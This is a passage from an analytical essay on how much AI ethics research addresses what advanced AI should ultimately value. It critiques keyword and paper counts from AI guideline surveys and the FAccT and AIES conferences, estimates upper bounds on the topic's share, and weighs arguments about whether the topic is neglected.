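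On this reading, the figures measure how many documents use certain words, not how much space they give to a subject. The keyword lists are also very unequal. AGI has two keywords, "agi" and "artificial general intelligence," while regulation has nine, including "right," "law," "personal" and "article," which can appear in a guideline on almost anything.

The two AGI keywords miss some relevant documents and find others that barely qualify. The Asilomar list refers to "superintelligence" and "advanced AI", so it would not match. The White House report would match even though the council played down the subject.

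The software may also have failed to extract the text of some documents. The most widespread word in the corpus, "use," appears in only 331 of the 436 documents, and it is hard to believe that the other 105 guidelines on AI never contain it. If some text is missing, all the shares in the table could be somewhat too low.

Gornet and colleagues drew conflicting conclusions from two further analyses of the AGI documents. When they grouped the words in these documents, the technical cluster disappeared, and they concluded that AGI didn't interest technical writers. But every group kept its usual size in a network of phrases, and from this they concluded that all kinds of actors use the term. Both analyses used only about 31 documents, so neither conclusion is very secure.

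The choice of what to count can determine whether a trend appears, as two OpenAI documents show. The company's 441-word Charter mentions AGI 12 times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a longer text that sets out the company's principles again, mentions it twice. Counting mentions would suggest a steep decline in interest, but counting documents that mention AGI would show no change. Both texts state the same mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

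### Agreeing on a word

Of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues counted, beneficence is the closest to the question of ultimate value. They found that the 41 documents that mention it rarely defined it and differed on who should benefit. The documents they cite for each answer give a rough idea of the range of views on who should benefit.

| Who should benefit | Documents cited |
|---|---|
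| Humanity | 8 |
| Everyone | 6 |
| As many people as possible | 3 |
| Customers | 2 |
| Society | 2 |
| The planet | 2 |
| The environment | 2 |
| All sentient creatures | 1 |

A document can appear in several rows. One short list from UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, appears in the rows for humanity, for as many people as possible and for the planet. The numbers are minimums. For example, the Asilomar list refers twice to benefiting all humanity but isn't one of the eight documents in the first row.

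These answers can conflict. An AI system could make chicken cheaper by packing more birds into each shed. Its designers could fairly say that it benefits customers, but anyone who applied the Montréal Declaration, the document that refers to all sentient creatures, would have to weigh the birds' suffering against the lower price. Yet a guideline that puts customers first and one that includes chickens each add one to the total for beneficence.

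The guidelines also differ on how to tell whether an AI system does good. A software industry association proposed customer demand as proof, while IEEE wanted new ways to measure human well-being. A gambling app, for example, could easily attract customers without improving their well-being.

The 60 documents counted under responsibility include opposing views. Jobin and colleagues cite one for the idea that AI should be accountable much as a person is, and six for the idea that only people can be accountable. Similarly, most of the documents counted under trust encourage it, but one warns against trusting AI too much.

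Corrêa and colleagues report that Fjeld and colleagues found the same problem with privacy. In a 2018 white paper on AI standards, Chinese officials accepted that AI could obtain more information about people than those people had agreed to share. In a discussion paper on national strategy, Indian officials wanted to educate the public so that people could give meaningful consent. A person whose data a company had collected without asking would have much better grounds for complaint under the Indian paper than under the Chinese one.

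Agreement on words still has some use, because critics can hold a company to a public promise of fairness. But a list of principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Jobin and colleagues point out that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while respect for privacy means giving people more control over their data. Two institutions with identical lists could resolve that conflict in opposite ways, and a count of their principles would show complete agreement.

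## Estimating the share of work on what advanced AI should value

Nobody seems to have counted the AI ethics papers on what advanced AI should ultimately value, so any estimate has to start from categories that researchers did count. Most of these are broader than the question of ultimate values. If a broad category contains every relevant paper, its share is an upper limit on the true share.

### The available proxies

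| Source | Category | Years | Papers in the total | Share | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Philosophy | 2018–2021 | 224 at FAccT | 11.3% | Overstates |
| Laufer and colleagues | Long-term impact | 2018–2021 | 224 at FAccT | 17% | Overstates (mostly other subjects) |
| FAccT | Normative foundations, as first choice | 2026 | 325 at FAccT | 9.2% | Probably overstates |
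| *Whose Safety?* | Normative and philosophical foundations | To 2025 | 4,226 AI ethics papers at ten conferences | 7.4% | Overstates |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Normative and moral reasoning | To July 2025 | 3,392 from both fields | 9.87% | Overstates |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Reward modelling and learning | To July 2025 | 3,392 from both fields | 10.14% | Overstates greatly |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Normative and moral reasoning | 2018–July 2025 | 1,775 at FAccT and AIES | 6.4% to 19.1% | Overstates |
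| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Metaethics and cross-cultural ethics | 2018–July 2025 | 1,775 at FAccT and AIES | 3.1% | Could go either way |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Normative work on value alignment and corrigibility | To July 2025 | 1,780 on AI safety | 4.6% | Could go either way |

The table omits the 7% of guidelines that seem to match "AGI", because guidelines aren't research.

Three of the shares, 7.4%, 9.2% and 11.3%, are fairly close together, though they come from different teams and years. The categories behind them take in nearly any philosophical paper, including one on what "bias" means, so the shares are better evidence of how much philosophy AI ethics contains than of how much of the field is about ultimate values.

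### What the 2026 FAccT figures cover

FAccT received 985 full submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 325, or 33%. The organizers rejected 52 without review for breaking rules on matters such as length and anonymity. Reviewers accepted 109 of the others in the first round and asked for revisions to 304 more, of which they accepted 216. FAccT reports the primary focus areas of the accepted papers:

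| Primary focus area | Papers | Share of 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35.4% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24.0% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12.3% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 9.8% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9.2% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9.2% |

A paper can fit FAccT's "normative foundations" area without addressing what advanced AI should value. According to the conference's call for papers, the area covers normative questions about data, computer systems, and how people design, evaluate and govern them. Papers can draw on philosophy of science, epistemology (the study of knowledge), moral and political philosophy, or science and technology studies. For example, a philosopher of science could ask whether a test of chatbots' reasoning measures reasoning, and an epistemologist could ask when a doctor should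 rely on a system that can't explain its advice.

Some papers on ultimate values could also be in other areas. "Experiences and interactions" includes studies of what people need from "real or envisioned" systems, so it could include a paper that surveyed the public and then argued that advanced AI should follow the public's wishes.

The count of 30 also excludes papers that listed normative foundations as their secondary area, and FAccT hasn't published how many did. If one in ten of the other 295 papers did, the total would double to about 60, or 18%.

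We also don't know how many submissions each area received. At the overall acceptance rate, 30 accepted papers would mean about 90 submissions on normative foundations. If there were 200, rejections by reviewers would explain the low share better than a lack of interest would.

A corpus built from the proceedings may contain even fewer of these papers in full, because FAccT lets authors present a paper but publish only its abstract so that they can still submit it to a journal or law review. FAccT (2025) reported that 11 of that year's 218 accepted papers appeared only as abstracts. Omitting 11 papers would barely change a count of fairness research, but it could greatly change a count of ultimate-value papers if philosophers use this option more than computer scientists do.

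### Why 9% can't be set against 69%

The 69% that Laufer and colleagues found for fairness is more than seven times the 9.2% for normative foundations, but this ratio is not even a rough guide to how much more work FAccT publishes on fairness than on values.

The focus areas mostly describe how researchers work, and fairness can appear in all six. An audit of a biased hiring tool belongs under evaluations, a method for making the tool fairer under system development, and an essay on what fair hiring requires under normative foundations. Laufer and colleagues would have coded all three papers as fairness. Most of the 30 normative papers in 2026 may also have been about fairness.

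The two counts also used different rules. Laufer and colleagues' shares add up to 169% because a paper could have several topics, while the 2026 shares add up to 100%. The papers' own authors, not independent readers, assigned the 2026 labels.

Such comparisons can be misleading even one year apart, as the evaluations area shows. More than half of the papers submitted in 2025 listed that area, which the program chairs said made the tag "somewhat uninformative." The apparent steep fall to 35.4% in 2026 is hard to interpret, partly because the 2026 figure covers accepted papers rather than submissions. In 2025, a paper could also list several areas, and reviewers could bid on any paper that listed one of theirs (FAccT, 2024). Authors who wanted a wide choice of reviewers therefore had a reason to list more than one.

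FAccT kept the same six areas for 2027, so its organizers could at least compare 2026 with 2027 if they count both years the same way.

### Two categories that pool both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grouped their detailed labels for remedies into broader categories, two of which are about values. Among the 3,392 papers that don't engage with the other field, 9.87% fall under "normative and moral reasoning" and 10.14% under "reward modelling and learning." Among papers that engage closely with it, both shares are higher, between roughly a quarter and three-eighths.

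The categories contain less philosophy than their names suggest. The normative and moral reasoning category covers metaethics, along with "empirical and computational methods" for studying people's preferences, norms and conflicts between values. A program that asks users to choose between two chatbot answers would fit this definition at least as well as an essay on which values are right.

Reward modelling and learning is less closely related to what advanced AI should value. The category has 471 labels in the safety set, including 122 for inferring human values from behavior and 78 for training models with feedback. Only 81 (17%) are for normative work on value alignment and corrigibility.

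The increase among engaged papers makes sense, because papers that bring the two fields together often do so by arguing about whose values AI should follow. K. R. Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (AIES 2024), which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, says that values "should not be assumed universal" and should come from the communities that will use a language model. Coders applying the narrow rule could disagree about this paper, as they could about Peter and Devlin's, because both focus on present-day language models.

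The increase hardly affects the overall share, though, because it involves so few papers. Even if 38% of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group were about normative and moral reasoning, those 62 papers would raise the share for the whole collection only from 9.87% to about 11%.

These percentages also combine ethics and safety papers, but the appendix has separate counts for the ethics papers. Doubling 9.87% to get a figure for ethics alone would be a mistake, because the coder went through the papers a second time and could then give any paper labels from either field's list.

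### An upper bound for FAccT and AIES

The appendix counts labels, and a paper could have up to three labels for remedies, so the number of labels in a category is the most papers it could contain. With four assumptions, this gives an upper limit for the two conferences.

1. Assume that every ultimate-value paper has at least one label under normative and moral reasoning. The ethics papers have 339 such labels, so at most 339 of the 1,775 papers qualify (19.1%).
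2. Assume that no paper qualifies only because of a label for work that the narrow rule normally excludes. These labels are eliciting people's preferences or values (114), designing rewards (20), cultural norms for robots (13), training models on a written set of principles (12), handling immoral commands (3) and detecting hypocrisy (1). Removing them leaves 176 labels: 71 for value conflicts, 55 for metaethics and cross-cultural ethics, and 50 for moral dilemmas.
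3. Assume that no paper has more than one of those three labels. The 176 labels then represent 176 papers, or 9.9% of the total. With as much overlap as possible, they would represent only 71 papers (4.0%).
4. Assume that all 176 papers meet the narrow rule's three conditions.

The result is a ceiling of about 10%. (It is only a coincidence that this is so close to the pooled figure of 9.87%.)

The first two assumptions could make the ceiling too low, because the coder may have filed relevant papers elsewhere. The most likely place is the label "democratic deliberation and social choice theories," which covers 63 papers in the human-computer interaction category. Some of these might argue that people should choose an advanced AI's values by voting. Adding all 63 would raise the ceiling to 239 papers, or 13.5%.

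The last two assumptions make the estimate too high, probably by much more. A paper on moral dilemmas might cover whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, but not more capable AI. A cross-cultural study might report that people in two countries want different things from a chatbot, without discussing whose wishes should count. If only half of the 176 papers qualified, the true number would still be 176 only if the coder had put 88 other qualifying papers in the wrong category.

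The data provide no useful lower bound, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't record how many of these papers address the ultimate-value question. The share depends on how many of the 176 would pass the narrow rule:

| Portion of the 176 that qualifies | Papers | Share of 1,775 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 18 | 1.0% |
| 25% | 44 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 88 | 5.0% |
| 100% | 176 | 9.9% |

A share of 1% to 3% seems most plausible. The closest label, metaethics and cross-cultural ethics, covers only 3.1% of the papers, and many of those probably concern present systems. FAccT, which published more than half of the corpus, excludes "purely hypothetical" problems. None of the six conference papers used to test the narrow rule clearly met it, although they weren't a random sample. This evidence is weak, and 1% to 3% is a guess, with only the ceiling following from the counts.

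The broad rule also counts arguments and evidence about which values or whose values today's systems should follow, and its upper bound is much higher. It would include many of the papers on eliciting values, so the first step's 339 labels are a better starting point than 176. Adding the 63 on democratic deliberation makes 402 papers, or 22.6%. This is also an upper bound, because many papers that only propose a method would still not qualify.

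Replacing the guess with a measurement would be fairly easy, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their labeled dataset. Two coders could read the 176 papers, or fewer if the labels overlap, and check a random sample of the rest for relevant papers the labels missed.

### Which comparisons survive

The same appendix lets readers compare topics within one corpus, under one set of coding rules. Each paper could have at most three labels, so a category with 755 labels must contain at least 252 papers. The table gives the fewest and most papers that each category could contain.

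| Category | Labels | Fewest papers | Most papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, justice and inclusive design | 1,795 | 599 (34%) | 1,775 (100%) |
| Governance, accountability and compliance | 755 | 252 (14%) | 755 (43%) |
| Transparency and explanation | 477 | 159 (9%) | 477 (27%) |
| The three labels closest to ultimate values | 176 | 71 (4%) | 176 (10%) |

At least 599 papers dealt with fairness, more than three times the ceiling for ultimate values. The fairness category includes 290 labels for involving affected people in design, which some readers wouldn't call fairness research, but without them it would still contain at least 502 papers. Both counts also exceed 402, the ceiling for ultimate values under the broad rule.

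Governance and accountability, which the coder put in one category, also have more papers than ultimate values under the narrow rule. They account for at least 252 papers, while ultimate values account for at most 176, or 239 if the papers on democratic deliberation are included. Under the broad rule the ranges overlap, so it is unclear which category is larger.

Splitting up the governance category weakens the conclusion a little. The law and regulation label covers 169 papers, slightly below the ceiling of 176 for work on ultimate values. But law and regulation would be ahead if just eight of those 176 papers failed the narrow rule, and far more than eight probably would. Work on transparency is also almost certainly more common than work on ultimate values, although its minimum of 159 papers is below the ceiling too.

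The ratio of fairness work to work on ultimate values can't be estimated precisely. Dividing the minimum for fairness by the maximum for ultimate values gives 3.4, but if only 18 papers qualified as work on ultimate values, the ratio would be at least 33.

We also can't determine from these figures whether AI ethics researchers write about ultimate values more often than AI safety researchers do. The upper limit of 9.9% for ethics combines three labels, while the 4.6% for safety comes from one, and either set could contain very few papers that qualify. We can't measure a trend over time either, because the appendix doesn't break the labels down by year.

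## Judging whether a topic is neglected

If about 2% of AI ethics papers deal with what advanced AI should ultimately value, the conclusion that researchers should write more of them depends on five premises. A count of papers can support only some of those premises.

| Premise | What a count can show | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The topic's share is small. | The share, with a margin of error | A definition that critics could accept |
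| 2. A small share means little work. | The number of papers | Evidence of their quality and influence |
| 3. Little work at these venues means little work anywhere. | The numbers in journals, books and other fields | Knowledge of where the likely authors publish |
| 4. That is less work than the question deserves. | Nothing | A moral judgment, and some idea of the stakes |
| 5. More work would help. | Very little | Evidence of past progress, and people able to do the work |

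The first premise is probably true for ultimate values, even though the 2% is only the middle of a rough guess of 1% to 3%. Any of the other four premises could be false even if the share is tiny.

### A small share of a growing field

AIES accepted 61 papers in 2018 and 238 in 2025. If three of the 2018 papers and seven of the 2025 papers were about ultimate values, the topic's share would have fallen from 4.9% to 2.9% even though the number of papers on it more than doubled.

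Something similar seems to have happened to research on accountability, explainability and sustainability. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) sorted 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 into five topics. The number of fairness papers rose from 2017 onward, while the numbers on these three topics stayed roughly constant, so their share fell only because other researchers had begun writing about fairness.

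A growing number of papers can still be too few. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane et al.) describes AI ethics as growing fast but "no match for the rate at which algorithmic systems are being developed." The same could be true of work on ultimate values if AI's capabilities advance faster than the research.

### One influential paper or many minor ones

"Gender Shades," which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published at the first FAccT in 2018, found that commercial software for analyzing faces made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. A count of papers gives it the same weight as an unread paper.

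Yet *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of image software to this one study. Microsoft and Amazon updated their products after public audits. *Saving Face* (2020) tested how well such products classified gender. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for a third company, Clarifai.

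The companies still had large gaps on other tasks, and *Saving Face* suggests that they may fix only what auditors test in public. One paper did more than dozens of others, but its effect was narrow. Whether ultimate values are neglected therefore depends on what the few existing papers have achieved, as well as how many there are.

### A sensible division of labor

Researchers may leave a topic alone because others study it better. Laufer and colleagues thought this might explain why FAccT's members gave philosophy low ratings, and people who tried out the questionnaire made a similar point about privacy. Septiandri and colleagues found 538 privacy papers, almost as many as the 557 on fairness, in a collection drawn mostly from general AI and computing venues, so a low count of privacy papers at FAccT would be poor evidence that the topic is neglected.

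Other claims of neglect depend on the sample in the same way. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found only 22 papers on behavioral topics, and none on addiction to AI or relationships with it, among the company and university papers it examined. Later that year, the AIES program included a study of AI companions and loneliness. These topics may well have been neglected, but some of the people likely to study them worked outside the sample.

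Dividing research between groups makes sense only if each group learns what the others have found. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" arrangement, which lets people with different priorities form a coalition without first settling their disputes. But problems that belong partly to both fields can go unstudied, and researchers in each field may rediscover what those in the other already know. For example, philosophers have long debated whether getting what you want makes your life go better. If the people who train AI on human preferences never read that debate, the topic is neglected in the work that needs it, even if there are many philosophy papers about it.

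### How much work the question deserves

Two readers could agree that 35 papers at FAccT and AIES are about ultimate values and still disagree about whether the topic is neglected. One might think 35 is plenty while people are losing loans and jobs to faulty software, while the other might think even 350 would be too few because the values of very capable AI could affect everyone born from now on.

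Birhane and colleagues would probably side with the first reader. They worry that speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from present harms, and they want the people whom AI harms most to guide the field. On this view, a low share for work on superintelligence is a good sign, and a rising share would be worrying.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, reports a related view, that people need an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI more than a "big ethics" of existential risk. One reason for this view is doubt about whether we can know how a superintelligent being would think. That is an objection to the fifth premise, since the question could matter enormously even if more papers wouldn't help answer it. The objection is stronger against predicting what such an AI would do than against asking what it should value, because we can discuss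 whether animals' suffering matters without knowing how a superintelligence would reason.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is closer to the second reader's view and criticizes academic AI ethics in particular. It argues that much of what researchers call AI ethics or machine ethics is the ethics of AI's designers. It also argues that metaethical work on AI is still relatively underdeveloped, and that the most important new questions will concern the ethics that AI might have of its own. One of these is whether, and how far, people should build moral theories into AI to get its own ethics started. This is close to the ultimate-value question, although the paper also covers what people would owe to such an AI.

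The case for studying these questions early is strongest if the first answers will be hard to change. Moral arguments also take years to develop, and a company about to release a model is unlikely to wait for them. But early work can be about the wrong kind of machine. An essay that assumed programmers would write an AI's goals line by line would need a lot of revision to apply to models that learn from human feedback.

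Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh focus more on problems that ethics and safety researchers could solve together than on which field should get the larger share. They don't ask the two fields to merge or adopt the same worldview, and they accept that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values. They give the example that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a language model against marginalized groups. Researchers from both fields could study such conflicts and find out who is harmed.

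Their proposals give only limited support for writing more papers on ultimate values. None of the five areas they suggest for joint work is specifically about what AI should value. In their data, value alignment is already the topic that connects the fields most directly, though mostly in work on present systems.

One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's five areas is the safety of many AI systems acting together. They found only six papers on it among the 163 that engaged at least somewhat with the other field, and they call the area underexplored. Six papers from such a selective group would be weak evidence of neglect on their own, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite separate research on why the problem matters. A claim that work on ultimate values is neglected needs the same kind of support.

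### The distraction argument

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, describes two arguments that keep AI ethics and AI safety apart, without endorsing or rejecting either. In the distraction argument, critics of AI safety say that concern about unlikely catastrophes uses up limited talent, money and attention, so that justice for marginalized groups has to wait.

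Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
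- Politicians write bills about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of existential risk causes any of the four effects. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does. Executives are prominent in many policy debates, including those over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second premise is also doubtful, because worry about one risk can draw attention to others.

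They concede that there could be some tradeoffs. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend her time cleaning the training data, which could do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Their verdict that the argument is "largely unsupported" seems fair, but it doesn't rule out distraction. Much of their evidence comes from individual cases in 2023 and 2024, and politicians may have divided their attention differently since. One of the seven researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

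Experiments provide better evidence about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about present problems. According to DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities, the study included three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The warnings made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that people can discuss distant dangers without becoming less alert to current ones.

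The best reply to the experiments is that few of their participants decide how to spend a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Money a foundation spends on one problem is unavailable for another, even if people can worry about both.

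*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) questions whether concern about AI's present harms competes with concern about existential risk. It argues that these harms can make other existential risks worse. For example, if false stories spread by AI made governments less able to cooperate in a pandemic, work on misinformation would serve both causes.

The distraction argument also needs some changes before it applies to ultimate values. An essay on whether AI should give weight to animals may not mention extinction, and how much other research it displaces depends on what its author would otherwise have done. A moral philosopher who would never have audited hiring software takes only a little of the reviewers' time away from that work. The topic makes up 1% to 3% of papers, so even doubling it would displace at most about three papers in every hundred. The argument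 is stronger when a funder has to choose between a philosopher and an auditor.

### The scoping argument

The scoping argument is a criticism of AI ethics. As Roytburg and Miller explain it, calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague for engineers to know what to change in a model or its training. An engineer asked to make a hiring tool just, for example, still has to know which errors to reduce, and for whom. Writing more papers won't help much if nobody can act on them.

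Ultimate values look even more open to this criticism, because "promote the good of every being that can suffer" gives an engineer much less guidance than "make the error rates equal."

One reply is that some work in AI ethics is very specific, such as datasheets, which document where a dataset came from, and model cards, which describe what a model can and can't do. A better reply is that many useful recommendations aren't for engineers. For example, a city council can decide against face recognition without anyone modifying the software. Some FAccT members surveyed by Laufer and colleagues complained that researchers make technologies slightly better without asking where people should use them.

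For ultimate values, another reply to the scoping argument is that developers can train a model to follow written principles. Some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied use this method, called constitutional fine-tuning, to work on whose values a model should have. If a philosopher made a good case that AI should give weight to animals' suffering, a developer could write that down as a principle and train a model on it. That principle would still leave open how much weight to give animals when their interests conflict with people's. The scoping argument is therefore a good reason to ask philosophers for more precise answers rather than to stop asking them.

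### What paper counts leave out

Suppose a foundation gives equal grants to a team that tests chatbots for bias and to two philosophers. The team publishes eight papers and the philosophers publish two. The philosophers received half the money but published a fifth of the papers. Counting staff could give a third answer, since a paper count treats a paper by twenty people the same as a paper by one person.

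Nobody seems to have measured how much money or how many staff AI ethics devotes to ultimate values. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics organizations still received funding as concern about existential risk grew. That finding is relevant to the distraction argument, but it doesn't show how those organizations divided the money among topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study and acknowledge that funding may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields.

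Influence on developers is easier to measure. Septiandri and colleagues checked which of their 1,747 papers US patents had cited.

| Topic | Papers | Papers cited in patents | Share of the topic's academic citations that went to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 25.5% |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 47.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 37.9% |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 26.2% |
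| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 52.0% |

Only 97 papers (5.6%) were cited in a patent, but they received 37% of all academic citations. Sustainability had the fewest papers and the highest rate of patent citations, so a topic's size is a poor guide to its influence. None of the five topics covers what AI should ultimately value.

Patents are also a better measure of influence for some topics than for others. A new privacy technique can become part of an invention, but an argument about who should be held responsible for a mistake usually can't. Septiandri and colleagues report that papers take more than eight years on average to reach a patent. The oldest papers were from 2015 and the data end in 2022, so an average that long means that most papers had not reached a patent by then, and many never will.

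They also found public code for about half of the papers. This is weaker evidence of influence, because they had deliberately added papers with public code to the collection they searched, and much of the code may have been written by the papers' own authors.

A handful of papers can also influence law. Septiandri and colleagues point out that a draft of the EU's AI Act refers to datasheets and model cards. They suggest comparing the topics of papers with those of new laws, which would be useful, but they did not do this themselves.

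Quality is even harder to judge, because researchers disagree about what makes a paper good. In a small survey by Laufer and colleagues, FAccT members gave work on developing algorithms fairly high ratings for intellectual merit but lower ratings for wider impact and future priority.

A large number of papers can also rest on narrow evidence. In an earlier review of 128 FAccT papers, Septiandri and colleagues found that 84% drew their participants only from Western countries. More papers like these would raise the count without showing how AI affects people elsewhere.

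### Checking a claim of neglect

*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) makes a typical claim of neglect. It argues that many authors have discussed how people should treat sentient AI, but "very few if any" have considered how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would regard people morally.

Whether the values of advanced AI are a neglected topic depends heavily on how the topic is defined. *Meta-ethics and AI* is about AI's own ethics, and a good deal of alignment research is about getting AI to care what happens to people. If both count, the topic has many authors. There may be very few papers if only those about a sentient superintelligence's moral attitudes count, but almost any topic looks neglected when defined that narrowly.

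A reader who meets a claim that AI ethics ignores a topic can ask:

1. Did anyone count the papers, and what rule decided which ones qualified?
2. How many papers are there, and is the number rising or falling?
3. Where would the people most likely to study this topic publish?
4. Has a single paper or book already changed what developers or lawmakers do?
5. Do the people who need the research know that it exists?
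6. How much work would be enough, and what moral view does that answer depend on?
7. What could another researcher realistically find out?
8. What would that person, or that money, do otherwise?
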